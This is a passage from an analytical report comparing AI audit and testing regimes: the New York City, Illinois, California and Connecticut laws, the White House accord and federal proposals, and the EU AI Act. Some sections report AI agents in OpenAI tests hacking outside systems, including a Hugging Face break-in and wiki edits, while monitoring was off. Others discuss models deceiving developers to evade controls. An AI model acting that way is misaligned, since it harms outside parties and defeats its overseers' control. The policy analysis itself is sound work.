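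Evidence that applicants rarely see the audits weakens both arguments, because an audit can neither reassure nor help applicants who don't read it. Officials are more likely to be falsely reassured. A city department that found only one problem among 32 companies could easily have believed the law was working, and lawmakers elsewhere might have copied it. On balance, the disclosures seem worth having, provided that nobody presents them as a passing grade. Requiring every employer that uses a scoring tool to say so, including those that consider themselves exempt, would be a modest change that makes the disclosures much more informative. People could then tell when an employer was using a tool without publishing an audit.

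### Who must have an audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. The state Senate had passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). California and New York State already had transparency laws for frontier AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to require outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden.

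The act applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later rounds of training. It requires audits only of "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue. This avoids New York City's problem with coverage, because only a few companies are that large and the state will publish a list of those that have registered. Anyone can then check whether each has posted its audit.

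The act covers *catastrophic risk*, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The act does not cover bias in hiring or most of the everyday harms that chatbots might cause.

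The duties begin at different times.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | The act takes effect. Large developers register with the state's emergency management agency. Developers publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| January 1, 2028 | Large developers must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a written plan for managing catastrophic risk |
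| January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as large, if later | Large developers must hire an auditor every year |

Developers must publish each audit within 30 days of receiving it, but the act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The framework and the audit become compulsory on the same day, so an auditor hired then would have almost no record of compliance to examine. The first public reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

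### What the Illinois auditor examines

The auditor checks compliance with only Section 10 of the act. That section requires the framework, the reports on new models and regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use, and it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering all the developer's obligations under the act, but the text gives it a narrower scope. The duties to report incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor could leave them out.

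The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards tied to those thresholds, the security of unreleased model files, the use of third parties to assess risk, and the danger that a model used inside the company will get around oversight.

In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and must describe and explain any material deviation. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given named senior staff the power to carry out the framework. The auditor must describe the methods and evidence, list the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report.

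The assessment of internal controls could be the most useful part, because it could expose lapses like OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in itself to Illinois, though. An event counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. It can also count if a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents killed nobody, and lawyers could dispute whether their behavior met the deception test.

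### Competence, independence and access

The Illinois act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists, and a small research group could qualify with its own staff. No public body approves auditors or inspects their work, and the act sets no penalty for doing an audit poorly.

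The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The act does not stop an audit firm from selling the developer other services, as Andersen did at Enron, unless a court treats those contracts as a financial interest. It also does not require the lead auditor to rotate or a developer's former employees to wait before auditing it. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether accepting free computing power from developers would disqualify METR, which does so.

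Auditors are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. This legal right is much stronger than access under a contract, which a developer can decline to sign. However, the developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits are understandable for documents that describe how to steal a model, but they would make it hard for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

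The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. Another part of the act keeps any unredacted report they hold secret, so the drafters evidently expected them to see one sometimes, but the audit provisions don't entitle them to it. An Illinois audit could be as heavily redacted as METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, and the officials who enforce the law could see no more of it than the public does.

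Only the attorney general can sue. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues put the price of a Level 2 audit at $1 million or more, so complying might not save a developer any money in the first year. The embarrassment of being the only company on the state's list without an audit is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

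### Auditing standards that nobody has written

The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" is a technical term for the rules on how to audit a company's financial statements. No equivalent exists for frontier AI, and the act does not direct any state agency to write one.

To fill the gap, accountants could use their *attestation standards*, which they already apply to matters other than company accounts, such as a cloud provider's security. A research group might prefer the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1. Either standard would help settle how an auditor plans the work and stays independent, but not how many past warnings to examine or how far a company can depart from its framework before the departure becomes "material". Two honest auditors could therefore disagree about whether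 the same developer had substantially complied, and developers could learn which auditor was easier to satisfy.

Financial auditing also had a legal requirement before it had written standards. In 1941, after a drug company had fooled its auditors with invented inventory, the SEC began requiring auditors to state whether they had followed generally accepted auditing standards. The accounting profession did not approve a written set until 1948, and the legal requirement gave it a reason to agree on one. A detailed test method written into the Illinois act would also have been out of date before the first audit.

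The accounting precedent is only partly encouraging. Accountants in 1941 had decades of shared practice to write down, a professional body to do it and an active federal regulator watching them, whereas AI auditors have a few dozen engagements, many of them confidential. But the Illinois act requires each auditor to publish a description of the methods used, subject to redaction, which could allow the field to compare methods.

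### Checking compliance without testing the model

An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer did what it said it would do, and can complete the audit without testing a model. The developer writes most of the requirements it has to meet.

The Illinois act requires developers to describe their thresholds in a framework but does not limit how high those thresholds may be. The invented company Larkspur, which released Heron without the safeguards required under its own 20% limit on hacking tasks, would clearly be in breach of the act. If Larkspur had set its limit at 60%, releasing the same model would have complied.

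This may reward vague promises, because a developer that misses a specific limit it committed to faces a penalty, while it is hard to show that a developer broke a commitment to "appropriate" safeguards. The act offers some protection, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders would notice if a 20% limit became 60%, but they would find it harder to object to a framework that had been vague from the start.

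There is still a good argument for beginning with compliance. Changing the prompt alone can move a model's score by several points, so a legal limit on a score could be close to arbitrary. Two auditors should, however, agree on whether the head of safety approved a release before or after the launch. A compliance audit can also cover testing. If a developer commits in its framework to having outsiders test each model for biological risks, the auditor can check that they did and what access they had. The weakness is that a developer can still commit to very little.

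### California's rules for auditors

California is setting up a system to vet the people who audit AI, though it has not required frontier developers to have audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026.

SB 813 concerns *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), private bodies that the state will recognize as competent to assess AI risks. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for choosing IVOs and procedures for suspending them by January 1, 2028. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. Hiring an IVO is voluntary. A court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

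The bill is now mainly a procedure for deciding who is qualified, but earlier drafts went much further. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that at first a developer could have defended itself against a lawsuit with a certificate from an approved private body. Legislators weakened that to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, then removed it. A later draft would have had a state commission develop standards for assessing AI systems, but legislators dropped that too. A California State Assembly committee analysis of one version noted opposition from technology trade associations.

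The companion bill, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, auditors must register before selling or conducting an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. Auditors may not examine their own work or seek a job with the client during the audit. Anyone who had a material part in the matter under audit as the client's employee must wait 12 months before auditing it. Reports must list anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit, but the final act does not include this ban.

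AB 1405 is more explicit than the Illinois act about the lack of standards. It requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Licensed accountants can satisfy many of AB 1405's requirements by following their own profession's rules instead, and complaints about them go to the state accountancy board. This gives accounting firms an advantage. They have experience gathering evidence and managing conflicts of interest, but their profession's rules don't cover testing a model for dangerous abilities.

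### Virginia's study and Connecticut's pilot

Virginia has asked a legislative commission to study IVOs and recommend how to license them. A licensing bill could follow in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

Connecticut is closer to trying the idea. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the state's consumer protection department will run a pilot with at most five IVOs from July 2027 to June 2030. A second act later replaced this part of the law with what a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) calls "substantially similar provisions". Developers may volunteer to have their models verified and can then use the result as evidence if someone sues them over an injury or property damage, but not if the attorney general or a state agency brings the case.

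Each IVO that applies must propose its own definition of an acceptable level of risk, ways to measure it, and target figures. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs and accepts no corporate donations, says the state sets the safety goals and the IVOs work out the technical criteria. The public act gives IVOs a larger role, because the state mostly approves or rejects what they propose, though it must also agree on minimum auditing standards with each of them.

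Each independent verification organization (IVO) could define acceptable risk differently, and a developer would be free to pick the one with the least demanding definition. The state's one strong remedy is to withdraw its approval from an IVO if a model the IVO verified causes the kind of harm it was supposed to guard against, and that harm was caused by a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. This would work for common harms, such as leaks of personal data, but would come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

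### One standard or several

These laws treat the main questions about an audit quite differently.

| Law | Who needs an audit | Who decides what counts as a good result | Who approves the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers that use a covered hiring tool | Nobody, since the ratio has no pass mark | Nobody |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Largely the developer, in its framework | Nobody |
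| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody under these two acts | Not settled | A state agency, through a register and a separate IVO designation |
| Connecticut, pilot | Volunteers | Each IVO, with the state's approval | A state department |

The states agree most about which developers to regulate and what those developers must publish. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois acts as following one core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. The Daily Herald reported that Pritzker presented the Illinois act as a step toward a national framework built by the states. Levi and colleagues see a patchwork. New York counts a risk as catastrophic at 100 deaths or serious injuries, while California and Illinois use 50. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois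 require a report within 72 hours. A company can handle such differences by following the strictest rule everywhere.

Illinois could have more influence on auditing than its size suggests. Developers will want to pay for only one audit a year, and SB 813 directs California's agency to accept, where practicable, reports prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. If three or four firms do all the Illinois audits, their working methods may become accepted practice across the country without being formally adopted. International accounting standards spread similarly after the EU made them compulsory. But the EU adopted standards that a permanent body had already written and would keep revising, while Illinois has created demand for audits without having such standards or a body to maintain them.

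The Connecticut pilot leads away from common standards, at least at first, because it invites IVOs to try different measures, which has some value while nobody knows which ones work. The state must evaluate the results by the end of 2028 and recommend laws for mutual recognition with other states where that would be useful. A state could fairly easily recognize another state's auditors if both had similar rules on competence and independence, but recognizing those auditors' verdicts would also mean accepting someone else's definition of acceptable risk.

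MLex (2026) expects similar laws to California's in other states in 2027, while Congress remains stalled. If Congress does pass a law requiring audits at least as strict as Illinois's, the Illinois agency can let developers follow the federal law instead.

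## The White House accord and the federal proposals

No federal law requires frontier developers to have an audit, but several of the largest have promised the president to bring in outside assessors. On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". That day, a Republican senator blocked a bill that would have forced developers to give a federal safety board early access to their models. The government also has a voluntary program for testing models before release, created under an executive order of June 2, but keeps the program's rules secret.

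### What the companies signed

The chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang) signed the accord, as did Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft, which agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, did not sign. Neither did Amazon, although Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that its founder, Jeff Bezos, was at the White House lunch that day.

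The accord is about a page long. It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and then asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls and audits. These closely resemble the checks a large company uses for its accounts. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the layers at length.

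| Layer | What the accord asks for | Counterpart in company accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment in training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking systems | Internal controls, such as requiring two people for each payment |
| 2 | An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | The internal audit department |
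| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work | The outside auditor's opinion on internal controls |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of the above and makes sure that problems get fixed | The audit committee |

Some of these measures would have helped in the summer of 2026. A second team assigned to check that the monitoring was switched on might have noticed that OpenAI was not running it on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The fourth layer, a board committee that hears directly from the internal team, could help when managers ignore warnings, because the team would not have to go through executives. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal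 safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Under the third layer, the outside assessor judges only whether the company's controls are operating as intended, and the company still decides what they are intended to do. The assessor could make this judgment without measuring how dangerous a model is.

The accord also goes somewhat further than the voluntary commitments that seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, made to the Biden White House in July 2023. Those commitments already included outside testing before release. The accord adds the board committee and the internal checking team, and its controls cover training as well as release.

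### What the accord leaves open

Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so she would profit from stricter rules on who may do them. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

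Larkspur, the invented company with the Heron model, could hire the consultants who designed its monitoring software. They could examine only the public chat product, not the internal models, and tell the board committee that everything works. Larkspur could then say it had fulfilled the third layer. A rival that let an unconnected team examine all its models for six months could make only the same claim. Anyone can check this point against the text, so Desai's commercial interest does not weaken it. Her interest is a better reason for caution about her remedy, since accreditation and independent quality review would favor established firms like hers.

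The four layers include no deadline and no duty to publish. The assessors report to the board committee, so customers and regulators may never learn what they found. The accord also specifies no penalty for a company that breaks its word. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. A company that falsely told customers or investors it had an independent audit might still break ordinary laws against deception, but it could avoid that risk by saying little about its audits.

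The companies did agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This could fill some of the gaps, and the people who train frontier models know a lot about what can go wrong with them. But the companies would be setting the standards for their own audits. When accountancy bodies wrote the first international accounting standards, they left their members plenty of room to continue their existing practices.

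Amodei called the accord only "a start", Basu reports, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text is consistent with both views, since it says that turning the measures into laws or regulations may make sense over time. When a reporter asked Trump why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he said it was "because they're outstanding people."

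Since the signing, Anthropic has given a METR team employee-like access, but Amodei had already proposed this, so the company might well have done it without the accord. METR's assessment also covers Anthropic's research speed, not whether the company's controls work. METR and Redwood Research's test of OpenAI's agent monitoring is closer to what the third layer describes.

On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Putting an intelligence chief in charge gives the group access to classified expertise but probably makes it less likely to work in public.

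### The June order and its secret framework

The executive order of June 2 gave officials two months to write a framework for government testing. A developer that takes part can give the government a new model up to 30 days before release. That is about twice as long as METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1.

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, first decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", and the benchmarking behind that decision can be classified, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Listed "trusted partners" can get access to a covered model before the public does. Officials finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and the finished text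 was supposed to contain rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and trade secret protection.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's scope comes from leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", and it excludes open models, which anyone can download.

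Leaving out open models is hard to justify on security grounds alone. The developer of a closed model can add safeguards after release or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it, so testing before release matters more for open models. The choice may have been practical, since early access for selected partners makes little sense when everyone will soon have the files, and an American program could not compel foreign developers to join. A voluntary program could still have invited American developers of open models to take part.

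### The fight over publication

The White House decided not to publish the framework and to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). On September 9, more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked Trump to release it, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), thanks the administration for its work on AI but argues that a federal process for reviewing frontier models must be public and that officials should develop it openly.

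The next day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the text. Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) reported that two Democratic senators asked the administration in October how much the industry had influenced the text.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against the concentration of presidential power, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The two sides reached an agreement in September, and the group narrowed its request to four kinds of record. On October 30 the government refused to release any of them, which The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described as happening despite the September agreement.

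The government did have to send an index of what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes it. The 30 records total 60 pages. The framework itself is a seven-page Word document dated July 31. Another seven pages are a draft executive order on AI security from May, which the government cites as the record covering its legal authority. The other 46 pages are mostly emails telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered model before release. The government says releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it cannot separate out any part that would be safe to publish.

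The government has a stronger case for withholding the partner lists than for withholding the framework. It says it derived the lists from customer lists that companies supplied in confidence, and foreign spies would want to know who has early access to a powerful model. The participating companies already have all seven pages of the framework, so it is harder to see why all of it must stay secret. The government could keep its test questions classified and still publish who must be told what, how long a review lasts and how a developer can object to a decision. The Federal Reserve has published far more than that about its bank stress tests.

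The index also provides evidence in a dispute over how voluntary the program is. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government is "deciding which models may be released, when, and to whom". The emails support the "to whom" part of this claim, because they show officials clearing particular customers for early access. The first is dated June 25, more than a month before the framework was finished. But the index does not show that officials have stopped a release or that a developer would face a penalty for ignoring them. Even so, a company that sells to the government or fears its displeasure may feel unable to refuse.

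Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy also favors the big developers, which have read the rules, and notes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Secrecy probably disadvantages developers of open models least, since the framework does not cover them. Secrecy matters more to a small company with a closed model near the frontier, which cannot tell whether its next release will be covered, and to customers who want early access but don't know how to qualify.

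### Proposals in Congress

The bill that failed on September 29 came from Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to prepare safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

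If the reporting duty had been in force over the summer, and the bill's definition of an incident covered the edits that OpenAI's agents left on a German wiki, the board would probably have heard about them weeks before the public did.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. The bill can still go through the normal process, but because it concerns the Commerce Department, it would probably have to pass through Cruz's committee.

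Cruz told the Senate that the bill would give too much authority to the board and the department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wants federal standards to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws. If a federal law overrode state laws without requiring audits, Illinois would lose its audit requirement before the first report appeared. Cruz said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risk with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported in mid-September that OpenAI was the most supportive of the committee's bipartisan talks.

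Views on testing do not split strictly along party lines. On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for mandatory testing before release. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, suggested a certification similar to international standards for quality management. Those standards govern how a company is run, so such a certification would provide little information about what a particular model can do.

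A House discussion draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have CAISI license independent verification organizations (IVOs). Members circulate a discussion draft for comment before introducing a bill, and it has no legal force. After the White House meeting, Speaker Mike Johnson promised further deliberation but did not commit to any legislation.

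| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Each company, with shared standards to follow | The company | Presumably the company | The company |
| June order and framework | The government, partly in secret | The government does the testing | Presumably taxpayers | Formally the company, since the program is voluntary |
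| Warner's bill | The AI Safety Board | The board gets direct access | Presumably taxpayers | The developer must wait 45 days and meet the board's enforceable standards |

The House draft would add a public licensing body between the government and the assessors. Licensing would determine who may assess models, but not who picks the assessor for a particular model or what result is good enough. Much of the scheme's value would depend on those two choices.

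### The case for government testers

A government body can give every developer the same test without depending on any of them for fees. It can also use classified information, as CAISI already does. If Congress gives it the power, it can demand records and delay a release, which METR's employees cannot do. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor of Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock market launches in history would regulate themselves when they could instead maximize the value of those launches.

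Testing capacity is a practical problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that six developers each release four covered models a year and that testing each model takes 30 days. On an average day, about two models would be under test. If release dates were random, four or more would be under test about 14% of the time. With the 45 days in Warner's bill, the average would rise to about three, and four or more would be under test about 34% of the time. Real releases probably cluster, because developers respond to one another's launches. A testing body would therefore need spare staff, who could earn far more at the companies they test, or it would have to cut some tests short.

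The objection about politics is more serious, and the secrecy of the June framework strengthens it. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) writes for Protect Democracy that the administration has used its regulatory power to pit companies against one another and has retaliated against AI companies over limits they placed on the use of their technology. He still wants rigorous testing of frontier models, but he objects that nobody outside can tell whether officials are judging a model's safety or its maker's loyalty. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help a developer show that it had been treated unequally.

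Cruz may have this in mind when he speaks of independent judges. A court could protect a developer from an arbitrary order, but it would need to act quickly, since a year-long case is of little use in a dispute over a 45-day review. The PCAOB, which the SEC supervises, is a precedent for giving one body several powers under another's oversight.

Government testers can also be captured by the companies they test. Three of the companies most likely to be tested commented on the draft framework before anyone else saw it. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published proposals for federal policy. Officials need the companies' technical knowledge, so some contact is unavoidable, but it is easier to judge how much the companies benefited when the result is public.

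### The case for licensed private assessors

Licensing is meant to combine public authority with private skills. An IVO could pay staff more than a federal agency can and would not have to wait for Congress to fund new posts. Licensing might also address Cruz's objection, since the government would oversee the assessors without running every test.

If developers can choose among licensed IVOs, they have the same reason to look for a lenient one as bond issuers had when choosing rating agencies. A license sets a minimum standard but does little about differences in strictness above it. CAISI could assign assessors rather than let developers choose them, or it could repeat a sample of the assessors' tests, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

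CAISI would also need people who understand frontier testing well enough to judge the assessors, so licensing reduces the shortage of government experts but doesn't end it. Licensing also leaves room for political interference. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and an administration that wanted to punish a company could pressure the company's assessor by threatening its license. Fixed terms for licenses and published reasons for withdrawing them would make that harder.

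### The case for auditors hired by developers

Developers can hire auditors now, without waiting for a divided Congress to act, and they already have contracts with outside evaluators. A company may also share more with an assessor it trusts than with a government that could use the information against it. That openness matters for the internal controls that the accord covers, because assessors have to read records and interview staff over months to check them.

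This arrangement has the weaknesses of company audits and credit ratings but lacks the public regulators that now oversee both. Desai proposes that assessors disclose their commercial ties before they begin, use defined criteria, accept independent review of their work and state in their reports what they left out. The signatories could adopt all of this at one of their meetings. Even then, a developer that disliked a finding could hire a different assessor next time, and Desai acknowledges that unwelcome findings are the real test.

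The Center for Democracy and Technology wants any assessment regime to cover the harms that most affect people and to protect the public more than the companies. The accord does poorly on both. It names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, while most people are more likely to encounter AI in a job application or a conversation with a chatbot. After an accident, a company could also defend itself by citing a favorable assessment it had never published. Warner's bill would protect the public better because its standards would be enforceable, but the board would have to decide how far beyond security they should extend.

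The three kinds of assessor could also divide the work. Government testers are best placed to examine weapons risks, where the evidence is classified. Private auditors are better suited to checking whether a company's warnings reach the right people, which requires long access to its staff. Desai adds that technical evaluators understand attacks and model behavior, while assurance professionals know how to test controls and evidence. In Desai's view, neither background alone qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system. An audit under the accord's third layer would need both kinds of expertise, but a company can meet the accord's written requirements with only one.

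## Testing and certification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is legally binding on frontier developers that sell in Europe, unlike the White House accord, which is voluntary. The act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. It treats AI systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring or face recognition, much as older EU laws treat toys and medical devices. General-purpose models come under separate rules, which rely on a voluntary code of practice and, since August 2, 2026, on the European Commission's power to test the models itself.

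### How a standard becomes proof of compliance

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out "essential requirements" in general terms and left the technical detail to standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, described the process in its reply to a complaint about AI standards. The Commission asks recognized standards bodies for a standard, their experts draft it, and the Commission checks the result against the law. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method but must then show that it is good enough.

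The AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. A standard could specify how to measure the system's errors, how to choose the test cases and what to record. Following the standard would be the safest option for most companies, so the people who write the standards have a large influence on what the law requires in practice.

### Who needs an outside assessor

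The outside assessor is called a *notified body*, usually a private testing company that a national authority has found competent and reported to the European Commission. Most kinds of high-risk system do not need one, according to *Article 43*, a page of the Commission's online guide to the act.

| High-risk system | Example | Who checks it before sale | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Face recognition at a stadium | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied the cited standards and prefers to check the system itself | December 2, 2027 |
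| Seven other sensitive areas, including hiring, education, credit and policing | A program that ranks job applicants | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety parts of regulated products | Software that finds tumors in scans | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | August 2, 2028 |

Under the EU AI Act, a company can sell a program that ranks job applicants without having an outsider examine it first. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a copy of the act's text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the company to check its own quality management system and compare its technical file with the act's requirements. The company must also confirm that it designed the program, and will monitor it, as the file describes. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark also found on European toys and appliances, and registers the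 program in an EU database. A national authority can demand the file later.

In the EU, Shortlist has to meet legal requirements on bias and accuracy, but its maker decides whether it does. New York City's law on hiring tools takes nearly the opposite approach, requiring an outside auditor but setting no pass mark.

The EU handles companies that exempt themselves better than New York does. A provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk despite being used in a listed area, perhaps because the system performs only a narrow clerical task. The provider must still document its reasoning and register the system, so outsiders can at least see who has claimed the exemption.

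Suppose another company sells Gatewatch, a face-recognition system that picks out banned fans at a stadium. If the system needs a notified body, the European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the steps. The company applies to one notified body of its choice and declares in writing that it has not applied to another. The notified body examines the company's quality management system and then Gatewatch's technical file. Where relevant, it gets full access to the data used to train and test the system. It can demand more tests, and must run its own if the company's tests do not satisfy it. It can examine the model's internal parameters only after every other reasonable method has failed.

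If Gatewatch passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which lasts up to four years for this kind of system. If Gatewatch fails, the body must refuse a certificate and give detailed reasons. The company has to report later changes that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether they require a new assessment. The notified body also periodically audits the company's quality management system.

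The written declaration stops the provider from collecting several opinions at once and paying for the most favorable, as banks did with credit ratings. Notified bodies must also tell one another about refusals, which makes it harder for a provider to try one body after another. But the provider still chooses and pays its notified body.

The tumor-finding software would go through the assessment that EU law already requires for medical devices, with the AI requirements added. A notified body must normally assess software of this kind. Manufacturers of some other products may check their own work if they follow harmonized standards. They keep that option when they add AI, provided that they also follow standards covering all the AI requirements.

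Completing the standards could therefore reduce third-party testing. If the duties already applied, Gatewatch would need a notified body, because no cited standards cover the act's technical requirements. Once such standards are cited, its provider could follow them and self-certify. The EU accepts this because a detailed standard leaves less to the provider's judgment, but a provider can still misapply a clear standard or cheat. The Commission can extend compulsory outside assessment to the other seven areas if self-assessment works badly and there are enough notified bodies.

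### Weak points of notified bodies

In the worst failure of this system, the German notified body TÜV Rheinland for years approved the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that was filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP hid the evidence before announced visits, and French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices unless something suggested a problem. EU medical device law now requires surprise visits. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but does not mention unannounced ones.

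The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changes who picks the assessor in a few cases. When one company develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for any third-party assessment the system needs before sale. The same applies to systems inside very large online platforms. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body, and the provider pays that body directly. This arrangement is closer to the Gujarat experiment than anything in the American laws is. It will cover few systems, because most high-risk systems do not need a notified body.

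The Omnibus also lists the types of AI that a notified body can apply to assess. AI agents fall under a code for "other emerging AI technologies". Product-testing bodies may assess AI in the products they already cover, but must apply for separate approval under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. Approval based on paperwork will be of little use, since a laboratory experienced with medical scanners may never have tested an AI agent.

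### Why the standards were late

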